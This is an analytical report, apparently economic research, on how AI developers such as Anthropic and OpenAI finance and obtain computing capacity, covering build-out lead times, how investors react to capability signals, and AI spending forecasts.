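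A large cash balance is still useful to a company that rents computing. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub, and landlords want evidence that their tenant will be able to pay. Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn puts their remaining contracted business at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, which would cover less than two months of Anthropic's payments due in the following year if those payments were spread evenly. Most customers pay by use and can leave at short notice.

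Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little computing, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Its cash adds a further margin of safety, and could also pay for a sudden increase in training if a supplier had computing to sell.

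### The large cloud companies and Oracle

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres and related spending over the coming years, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). That article is an AI-generated news summary, but better sources support the total. Goldman counts $1.7 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in purchases, or $3.6 trillion altogether.

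Alphabet has the largest share, at nearly $1.1 trillion. Fitzgerald quotes the company's figures of $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in unstarted leases and other obligations. 金融界 reports that Alphabet's total is almost eight times the level of a year earlier, and that Meta's is more than $800 billion.

These sums cover energy, buildings and chips that Alphabet plans to resell, as well as equipment for its own data centres. The $515 billion that four of the companies spent in nine months equals 17% of the $3 trillion total, but this percentage doesn't measure progress, because the total includes only money still to be paid.

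The table sets the four cases side by side. A dash marks a figure that is not firmly established.

| | Announced | Contracted | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years | About $300 billion between OpenAI and Oracle | — | — |
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion over eight years | More than $665 billion | Up to $133 billion in 2026 | About $17 billion on computing in 2025 (estimate), with $50 billion planned for 2026 |
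| Anthropic | $50 billion for US infrastructure | $900.9 billion, nearly a quarter of it conditional or terminable | About $141 billion by October 2026, then $117.6 billion | $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Large cloud companies and Oracle | $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, without Oracle | More than $3 trillion | $296 billion of bonds in 2026 | More than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, without Oracle |

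### Counting the same equipment twice

The rows of that table can't be added together. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle appears in the first two rows, and Oracle's spending to fulfil it appears in the last.

Suppose a developer signs a five-year, $10 billion contract for computing. The cloud provider spends $7 billion on a data centre to serve it and keeps the other $3 billion for electricity, staff and profit. It pays for the data centre partly by selling bonds.

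| Headline | Sum | What the money does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's contract | $10 billion | Pays for five years of computing |
| Cloud provider's capital expenditure | $7 billion | Buys the data centre and its equipment |
| Cloud provider's bonds | $5 billion | Cover part of the $7 billion |
| Chip maker's orders | $4 billion | Are part of the $7 billion |
| Apparent total | $26 billion | |
| New data centre | $7 billion | |

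All four headlines are true, but they refer to the same $7 billion data centre. Adding just the developer's contract to the supplier's capital expenditure gives $17 billion, more than twice the real investment.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed commitments worth $1.4 trillion, of which about $960 billion will go to Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those four companies will use the income to pay for data centres, many of which are already counted in their own $3 trillion of commitments. Adding the two figures to get $4.4 trillion could therefore overstate the total by as much as $960 billion.

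Leaving out all the developers' contracts would undercount investment. The remaining $440 billion or so will go to suppliers such as SpaceX, CoreWeave and the companies that lease out Broadcom's chips, and the five companies' accounts mostly don't include those suppliers' equipment. The most reliable way to measure investment is to count each piece of equipment once, when its owner pays for it, and to treat the developer's rent as the income that repays the owner.

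## The time from funding to a larger training run

Purchased chips still need a building, power and testing before they can train anything. A funded developer can add chips to a training run in three ways, which differ greatly in speed.

| Route | Time until the chips can start training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Move its own chips from customers and experiments | Hours to about three weeks | Lost sales and research |
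| Rent chips that are already installed | Weeks for the first chips, two to seven months for a very large order | Somebody must have chips to spare |
| Order chips and build a data centre | Usually one to three and a half years | Power, memory and construction |

A large run then takes several months more, so the new model arrives later still.

### Moving chips the developer already has

Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across different chips and cloud providers. With software like this, a developer can reassign chips as soon as its managers decide to. In early 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was reassigning chips every night, when fewer customers were using its models. On one day that February, it used up to 278 servers for customers but about 227 on average, which left an average of 18% of the peak number free for research and training.

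Starting one very large run takes longer, because engineers must find faulty machines and test the software at the new size. xAI took 19 days to go from the first rack of chips to the start of training at Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*. Chips that already work should need less time, so three weeks is a cautious estimate if they are all at one site. Chips scattered over many sites can serve customers well, but the links between sites may be too slow for a single run.

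The gain from this route depends on how the developer spreads its runs over the year. Final runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. If OpenAI had spread them evenly, it could have tripled their compute by cutting other research and training by 22%. If they had all fallen within four months, they would have used 30% of the compute available in that period, and tripling them would have taken 90%, which would have stopped most other research during those months.

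Moving chips from serving customers to training reduces sales. If half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for serving customers, each dollar of computing it moved to training could have cost it more than three dollars of revenue.

### Renting chips that already exist

Anthropic ran short of computing power in early 2026. It had planned for tenfold annual growth but got an 80-fold surge, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It turned to SpaceX, which already had chips running in Memphis.

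| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Anthropic and SpaceX signed the first agreement |
| 6 May | Anthropic announced that it would get all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month |
| May and June | Anthropic paid a reduced fee while SpaceX added capacity, including newer chips at Colossus II |
| June | The agreed capacity was about 325,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month at the full rate |
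| October | The companies had raised the fee to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery |
| December | Anthropic expects to have all the capacity |

*SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) gives the signing date, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives most of the later terms. Anthropic still listed December as the delivery date in a filing on 10 November, according to *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (钛媒体, 2026).

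The first chips were therefore due within about four weeks of signing, the first large block within two months, and a much larger one within seven. SpaceX's revenue suggests it delivered. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $1.68 billion a month in revenue in the third quarter, already more than the full fee agreed in June.

SpaceX could move this fast because it had the chips, the building and the power. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji) reports that Musk leased out Colossus 1 after moving his own company's training to Colossus II. The SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026) confirms that the next Grok model was training at Colossus II. A developer can't count on a rival having 220,000 spare chips, so this case is closer to the best that renting can offer than to the average.

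Google's agreement with SpaceX took somewhat longer, about four months from when SpaceX disclosed it on 5 June to when payments were due to start in October. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029 and could cancel if SpaceX did not provide the chips by 30 September, after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026).

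If the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 were all H100s running at 40% utilisation, a four-month training run on the whole site would use about 9×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's training compute. But Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the capacity was for paying subscribers. The deal could still have helped training by letting Anthropic keep other chips on research.

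A developer can also lose rented chips quickly. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end one of their agreements with 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the other from March. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Anthropic could therefore lose the chips partway through a four-month training run. It plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, but Cape Fear Advisors found that nearly all the payments under Anthropic's conditional or terminable contracts fall due after September 2027, and SpaceX could take its chips back by April or May of that year.

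Anthropic's other agreements are slower because much of the capacity did not exist when it signed them. Amazon agreed in April to supply up to five gigawatts, including nearly one gigawatt by the end of the year, about eight months later. Another five gigawatts, from Google and Broadcom, will start to come online in 2027.

### Ordering chips and building a data centre

Making an advanced AI processor takes three to four months. The manufacturer then packages it with high-bandwidth memory, and another company assembles the finished chips into servers. The whole process takes about half a year, but customers usually wait longer because other orders are ahead of theirs.

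The table gives rough lead times for a large American project. Suppliers rarely publish their waiting lists, so the figures for power and packaging are the least certain.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Chips | About six months to make, though Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Micron had sold their 2026 output by December 2025 |
| Packaging | Weeks for each batch, but about a year to add a production line |
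| Grid connection | Often three years or more, and up to seven in the busiest areas |
| Large gas turbines, for power on site | Often three years or more |
| Construction to operation | Just over a year to 3.6 years |
| Fitting out and testing | 19 days at Colossus 1, often months elsewhere |

The construction times come from Epoch AI's map of the largest American sites, as reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Testing can take months because the builder must install cooling, power and computers and then configure them for the customer, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All the Data Centers*.

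These stages overlap, so the total time depends mostly on the slowest one. A developer can shorten the wait by taking over a project that already has land and power. Extra money helps much less once a site is waiting for a grid connection, although its owner can pay more for smaller generators or batteries.

Two sites have well-documented dates. Epoch AI measures Colossus 1 in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

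| | Colossus 1, Memphis | Stargate, Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first computing | 122 days | About 15 months, from June 2024 to September 2025 |
| First stage | 100,000 H100 equivalents by 2 September 2024 | Two buildings drawing a little over 200 megawatts |
| Next stage | Doubled by 17 February 2025, five and a half months later | Six more buildings, planned for mid-2026 |

xAI saved time at Colossus 1 by using an empty factory and bringing in its own gas turbines. Few developers can find a suitable building with power nearby, so Abilene is a better guide to how long a new site takes. Even 15 months is quick for a site of that size.

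The wait can be longer when measured from the date of funding. Meta's partners raised $27.3 billion for the Hyperion campus in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the campus's first phase will start operating 27 months later, in January 2028.

Developers can also change their minds during construction, and local communities can resist new data centres. Money can't easily speed up these decisions. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and it also describes local opposition in Michigan and a ban on further data centres in Lordstown, Ohio. Epoch AI still considers it possible to finish the whole Stargate programme by 2029.

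### Microsoft's late deliveries

Microsoft could afford more computing than its suppliers could deliver in 2026. In October, it cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because, its finance chief Amy Hood said, outside suppliers had postponed some AI computing contracts to the first half of 2027 (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft counts some long leases as capital expenditure when they begin, so a late data centre lowers its reported spending even if another company is building it.

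The delays were at neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out AI chips. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that a Business Insider investigation used satellite images to trace the delays to the neoclouds' construction sites. One of the suppliers, IREN, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud business brought in $200 million in the latest quarter, or $800 million annualised, so it needs to grow fivefold to reach that target.

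The $5 billion is only 3% of Microsoft's forecast, and the company expects its spending to speed up in the first half of 2027. The delay is therefore weak evidence about demand or Microsoft's finances, but it shows that a rich buyer with signed contracts can still have to wait months for computing.

### When money grows faster than supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. That is 2.5-fold growth a year. A developer that always bought the same share of these chips would triple its purchases of computing power in about 14 months and increase them tenfold in about 30.

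A developer that wants its purchases of computing power to grow faster than the supply has to take a larger share of it. If a developer now buys 10% of new computing power, tripling its purchases within six months would require 19% of the supply, leaving other buyers with 10% less than if its share had stayed the same. Increasing its purchases tenfold within a year would require 40%, leaving the others with a third less. Some of those other buyers, including Google and Meta, have the money to compete for that supply.

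Chip supply can respond to a surge in demand, but the best example comes from when the market was smaller. Epoch AI found that additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia was then a much smaller customer of the factories that make and package its chips, so it could take over capacity that had served other products. A similar surge now would have to rely more on new factories.

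More recent evidence is mixed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, in a single quarter. That shows how fast one supplier can grow once its production lines are ready. Growth across the industry may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

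While supply is tight, part of any extra money goes into higher prices:

growth in computing = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

A developer that tripled its spending would get only twice as much computing if all its prices rose by 50%, as rents on some of CoreWeave's older chips did in the third quarter of 2026. Long contracts reduce this effect by fixing the price of the computing a developer already rents. If OpenAI kept its present prices for the computing in its planned $36 billion training budget and paid 50% more for the rest, tripling the computing would cost $144 billion a year, compared with $108 billion at present prices.

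Anthropic's deal with SpaceX also suggests how much a lab will pay to get compute quickly. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 chips, or about $5.30 per chip-hour, compared with a common benchmark of $2 for an H100. Some of the difference is because the chips are newer and faster.

Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by more than half in the first quarter of 2026, partly because manufacturers had moved production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The AI build-out has therefore also raised costs for makers of phones and personal computers.

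Delay is also costly for chip owners. Ambition Capital argues that chips earn most of their rental profit in their first 12 to 24 months, so a six-month wait for power destroys much of their value. The rising rents on CoreWeave's older chips suggest that the loss is smaller while computing is scarce, but it would be larger if supply caught up during the wait.

Some of the computing that one developer gains is taken from another. xAI was already using the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, or had them available, so the deal did not immediately add to the world's computing. SpaceX told the market regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". High prices eventually encourage suppliers to build more, but a developer that needs chips within months mostly has to outbid other users.

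### How much of the new computing goes to training

Developers divide their computing power among customers, experiments and final training runs, but seldom publish the split. The table combines the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its last row assumes that serving customers cost Anthropic 30% to 40% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| | Total computing | Training and research | Serving customers | Share for training and research |
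|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | $8–9 billion | $8.4 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan | About $50 billion | About $36 billion | $14.1 billion | 72% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $3.1–4.8 billion | $5.1–6.8 billion | 31–48% |

Training and research can take a different share of new computing than of total computing. OpenAI's figures imply that more than 80% of the computing it is adding in 2026 will go to training and research. That is probably too high, since the 2026 plan is only a rough estimate. Anthropic's figures imply a share of 25% to 46% for its growth in computing between an average quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

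A reasonable central estimate is that research takes about half of the two companies' new computing, but anything from a quarter to three-quarters would fit the evidence. The share is probably lower across all new AI chips, because many of them rank advertisements or run finished models for businesses. Final training runs use much less. They were found to take 10% to 23% of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which would be roughly 5% to 12% of a developer's total if research takes half.

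A sudden push could change these shares within months. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, a developer that started with 100 units of computing, split evenly between training and customers, would have 260 units a year later.

| After one year | Training | Customers | Growth in training |
|---|---|---|---|
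| Same split as before | 130 | 130 | 2.6-fold |
| All new computing goes to training | 210 | 50 | 4.2-fold |
| The developer also moves 20 units from customers | 230 | 30 | 4.6-fold |

The second case is the most a developer could do without cutting service to existing customers, and the developer would still have to turn away new ones. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to serve it.

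Newer chips reduce this conflict somewhat. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, grew 4.6-fold in the same year, nearly twice as fast as raw computing capacity. A developer could serve customers on its newest chips, which do more of this work per unit of computing, and leave more of its older chips for training. But a very large training run also works best on the newest chips, so research teams and customers may still compete for them.

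## How investors respond to a show of AI capability

Investors pay for computing long before it earns its cost back, so their spending depends on what they expect AI to do. A capability signal is public evidence, such as a new model, a scientific result or a surge in revenue, that AI can do something valuable it couldn't do before. A convincing signal could lead shareholders, lenders and company boards to commit more money at the same time, which is the most likely way for a sudden jump in training budgets to begin.

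### When a better chance justifies the cost

In the simplest account, an investor pays for a project when:

chance of success × payoff > cost

Suppose a developer needs $50 billion for a much larger training effort, and success would be worth $1 trillion to its owners. If the chance of success is 2%, the expected payoff is $20 billion and investors should refuse. If a new result raises the chance to 10%, the expected payoff rises to $100 billion, twice the cost.

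The break-even chance is the cost divided by the payoff, or 5%. A signal that raised this investor's estimate of the chance from 2% to 4% would bring in no money, while a rise from 4% to 6% could bring in the full $50 billion. Total spending rises more smoothly because investors disagree about the odds and pass the threshold at different times.

The timing of the payoff matters too. For an investor who requires a 10% yearly return, $1 trillion in ten years is worth $386 billion today. A 10% chance of that payoff is worth $39 billion, less than the cost. If the payoff were five years away, the same chance would be worth $62 billion. Evidence that AI will succeed sooner can therefore bring in money even if the odds of success stay the same.

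A signal is more credible if outsiders can check it and it is hard to fake. A computer-checked mathematical proof meets that standard better than almost any other evidence. But few customers pay for theorems, so investors learn more from a proof about what AI can do than about what it will earn. Revenue is better evidence of earnings, though it comes later and companies can count it in different ways. To move share prices, a signal also has to surprise investors, because prices already reflect the progress they expected.

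### Waiting for proof and fear of rivals

Even at a 10% chance of success, the investor might do better to wait. Investing now brings an expected profit of $50 billion. Suppose another company will run a test within a year that settles whether the approach works. An investor who waits makes the $50 billion investment only if the test succeeds, for an expected profit of $95 billion. Discounted for the year's delay, that profit is worth $86 billion today, which is still more than the investor would expect from investing now.

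Competition can reverse this result. If rivals would capture 40% of the payoff during that year, waiting is worth $50 billion, the same as investing now. If they would capture more, investing now is worth more than waiting. Staged payments let an investor join early but hold back some of the money until there is more evidence.

Large companies often stress the danger of investing too late. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting. Google can use spare data centres for its other businesses, so overbuilding costs it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Because companies also fear their rivals, one company's success can lead several others to spend more, even if each is unsure that the investment will be profitable.

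### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft announced a new multi-year investment in OpenAI 54 days later, on 23 January 2023. The press put the amount at $10 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the deal, though it may have increased the sum. ChatGPT attracted about 100 million users in two months, which showed commercial demand as well as capability.

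DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, at first led some investors to conclude that developers would need fewer chips. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, and DeepSeek had reported a computing cost of only $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model R1 was built on. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, erasing about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

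The expected-value formula allows for either reaction, because cheaper training reduces the sum needed for any one model but also makes more projects worth funding. In this case, spending rose. By 6 February, Alphabet had announced about $75 billion of capital expenditure for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 levels. They had probably planned most of this before R1 appeared, so the budgets are better evidence that DeepSeek didn't deter them than that it attracted new money. Nvidia's shares had recovered by June.

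### Anthropic's revenue and valuation

Anthropic's revaluation in 2026 is the clearest case of investors committing a very large sum after a show of AI capability. The table compares its valuation with its annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The last revenue figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, so it is slightly out of date for a November valuation.

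| Date | Annualised revenue | Post-money valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5 billion | $183 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | $965 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $67 billion | $1.5 trillion | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation rose 2.5-fold in the three and a half months between February and May, while its revenue rose 3.4-fold, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February. Revenue growth would explain the whole increase in valuation even if investors' view of the company's future had stayed the same or become slightly more cautious.

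Anthropic announced in the same statement that its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier in May and that it had raised $65 billion. The funding therefore came within four weeks after that milestone, although investors had been watching sales climb since the winter.

Oreskovic reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. But growth had begun to slow by the time the company listed. Mowshowitz gives an early figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue, only 45% more than in the second quarter. Together these figures imply that revenue rose about 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters, from about $4.8 billion to $11.6 billion.

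Mowshowitz thinks customers were less impressed by some of Anthropic's newer models and more impressed by OpenAI's. Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell only about 4% after the third-quarter figures. He attributes the small drop to investors already knowing about the difficult period. The November listing still valued the company 55% higher than in May, roughly matching its run-rate growth.

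New capability probably started this sequence, since customers bought much more of Anthropic's coding tools as its models improved. Most investors didn't have to judge the models directly, because they could see how much customers were paying.

### OpenAI's autumn

OpenAI produced some of the strongest scientific evidence of AI capability in the same autumn that it struggled to raise money. On 6 October 2026 it published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. They included faster methods for multiplying very large numbers and computing the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed these methods in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI settled a decades-old question about how many steps it takes to multiply two large matrices.

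Two days after the October results, AI shares fell because the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Earlier press reports had put it at $68 billion. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% and the S&P 500 fell 0.5% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Shares in companies that depend on OpenAI's spending fell further, including CoreWeave by 8% and Oracle by 5.5%. Nvidia fell 2.9%.

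The $68 billion revenue figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, which made it easier to compare with Anthropic's figures, while the $50 billion figure was net revenue. OpenAI hadn't lost any customers, but investors who had relied on the larger figure had reason to trust the company's next one less. Part of the market's fall may have been an overreaction, since Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported that futures on American technology shares rebounded the next day.

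The presentation also gave a growth rate of 77%, which Wheatley describes as growth during the third quarter and Deutscher as growth over a year. Yearly growth of 77% would put the run rate at about $28 billion in September 2025, more than twice OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025, so Wheatley's version is much more plausible. It also fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said: growth was slow in the first half of 2026 and sped up after the company launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. The new model may therefore have helped raise OpenAI's run rate from about $28 billion to $50 billion in one quarter.

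That growth then stalled. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). The mathematical results may eventually bring in customers, but they did not visibly increase sales within eight weeks.

Over the same period, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that investors disliked the company's opaque accounts and how fast it was using up cash. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million in the third quarter.

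AI shares fell again on 4 December, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its sales target. The Nasdaq was down 2.4% that afternoon, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Nvidia, which was also likely to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, fell almost 8%. But CoreWeave fell 12%, and its rivals Nebius and IREN fell 11%. Anthropic's shares rose 4%, which suggests that some investors saw OpenAI's weakness as good for Anthropic.

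### Whether revenue matters more than demonstrations

The table gives the first money that followed each signal. A dash means that no new money can clearly be traced to it.

| Signal | First money afterwards | Delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Microsoft's investment | 54 days | $10 billion announced |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's run rate passing $47 billion, May 2026 | Series H | Under four weeks | $65 billion announced, at most $50 billion new |
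| OpenAI's mathematical results, October 2026 | First part of its autumn round | 31 days | $11 billion paid, of $30 billion first sought |

Nvidia's shares fell a week after DeepSeek released R1, and AI shares fell within a day of the reports about OpenAI. New money took from a few weeks to two months to arrive. A new fundraising effort would take longer, because Microsoft was already negotiating with OpenAI before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI began seeking its autumn round before it published the mathematical results. If a signal has to show up in sales first, the wait can grow by another quarter or so, as it did after OpenAI's June launch.

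The 2026 cases suggest that revenue matters more than demonstrations when a company is raising tens of billions. Anthropic's sales surged, and investors paid more than they had offered months earlier. OpenAI published remarkable mathematical results while its sales stalled, and investors offered less than it wanted.

Several other differences between the companies could explain the same pattern. OpenAI was losing far more money and asking investors to accept a much higher price than in March. Its round also coincided with a fall in AI shares, which Landymore links to worries about AI spending and to possible regulation after the November elections. Anthropic's listing competed for some of the same money. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports the *Financial Times*'s view that Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation had also made OpenAI's price harder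 to defend. Without the mathematical results, OpenAI might have raised even less.

Investors seem to have cared about losses and the reliability of the accounts as well as sales, since revenue alone doesn't explain OpenAI's difficulty either. Its original asking price of $1.4 trillion was 28 times its net revenue run rate. Measured against its gross run rate, which is closer to Anthropic's method, the price was only about 21 times revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic when it listed.

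Investors sometimes fund AI labs that haven't released a product. In 2025, Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion this way at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about the same sum that year before its first release. OpenAI and Anthropic now need much larger rounds. A few specialist investors can supply $2 billion based on the founders' records, but a company raising $50 billion has to convince many institutions that can't easily judge the research themselves.

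A demonstration could still raise very large sums quickly if its commercial use were obvious. If a model could do most of an accountant's or programmer's job, for example, buyers could estimate the savings at once. With a mathematical proof, investors have to guess whether the same ability will carry over to paid work.

### Forecasts that assume a surge

Several well-known forecasts of AI progress include an assumption about how much people will spend on it. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two to two and a half years.

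Cotra capped spending on the final training run at 1% of the yearly output of the largest national economy, after looking at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Cotra reasoned that a government might spend 1% of output a year for five years on something so valuable, or 5% of one year's output in total. If the whole effort cost five times as much as the final run, the run itself could cost 1%. For the United States, that is now about $300 billion.

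The forecast for the largest training run has held up well, since the most expensive one on record cost between half a billion and a billion dollars. But Cotra's growth rate, a doubling every two years or 41% a year, was much too low for developers' wider budgets. OpenAI's total computing spending has tripled each year, and Anthropic's has quadrupled. The wider AI build-out has also passed the scale of the historical projects. Analysts expected the four large cloud companies and Oracle to invest $777 billion in 2026, about 2.5% of American output, although some of that goes abroad or to purposes other than AI.

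Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic gains attract more investment, and the investment pays for better AI.

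In Davidson's model, investors start to raise their spending much faster at "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The largest training run can then grow quickly by using a bigger share of the world's existing AI chips. Once it uses a large share of them, it can grow only as fast as companies add more chips.

Something like the wake-up in spending has already happened, probably before AI earned nearly as much as the threshold might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was about $117 billion in autumn 2026, less than 0.3% of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn in a year. Revenue understates how many tasks AI can do, because AI usually costs far less than the labour it replaces and customers don't use it for everything it could do. But the AI industry's capital expenditure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so investors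 were clearly acting on expected revenue as well as current sales.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model published by Epoch AI, makes the largest forecast of the three. It predicts that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model was published. In its default setting, investment jumps straight to about a fifth of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of output.

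The model reaches such a large figure because automation would be so valuable. If AI could do all the work for which people now earn $50 trillion a year, reaching that point even one year sooner could be worth tens of trillions. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a single planner who chooses investment to maximise the value of everyone's future consumption and who, in the main version, is assumed to know how automation will develop. Spending too fast raises the price of computing because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand immediately, but in the default setting the gain from automation outweighs this.

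Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons real investors spend less. Letting developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the initial investment. Adding uncertainty had a larger effect. Investors faced an even chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks or that it could automate everything. Together the two changes lowered the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. Investors in this version update their beliefs as they see what AI can automate, which is the model's equivalent of responding to a show of AI capability.

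| Forecast | Spending | Ceiling | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's output for one run, about $300 billion | Largest known run cost $0.5–1 billion, but developers' computing budgets grew three- to fourfold a year |
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth speeds up when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks | Limited by the share of the world's chips one run can use | Large technology companies' capital expenditure rose 73% in 2025 and an expected 87% in 2026 |
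| GATE, 2025 | Rises above 10% of world output, starting near 20% by default | No fixed limit, but faster spending raises costs | AI investment is about 0.8% of world output |

GATE's figure of 10% of world output is about $12 trillion a year today, twelve times current investment. Epoch AI warns against treating the model's numbers as precise predictions and calls some of them unrealistic, so they are a poor guide to how much investors will spend next year. But investment rose from roughly 0.2% of world output in March 2025, as implied by a comparison Epoch AI made that month, to 0.8% by May 2026. If both figures count similar spending, investment quadrupled in 14 months, rising very quickly before most of the revenue arrived, as GATE predicted.

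### What bond yields suggest

Interest rates offer another way to find out how much AI progress investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who fear that they won't be alive to spend their savings also save less. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). A standard formula expresses it:

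real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth

The real interest rate is the interest rate after subtracting inflation. Theta (θ) measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time, and economists often set it between 1 and 2. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction and a theta of 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add two percentage points.

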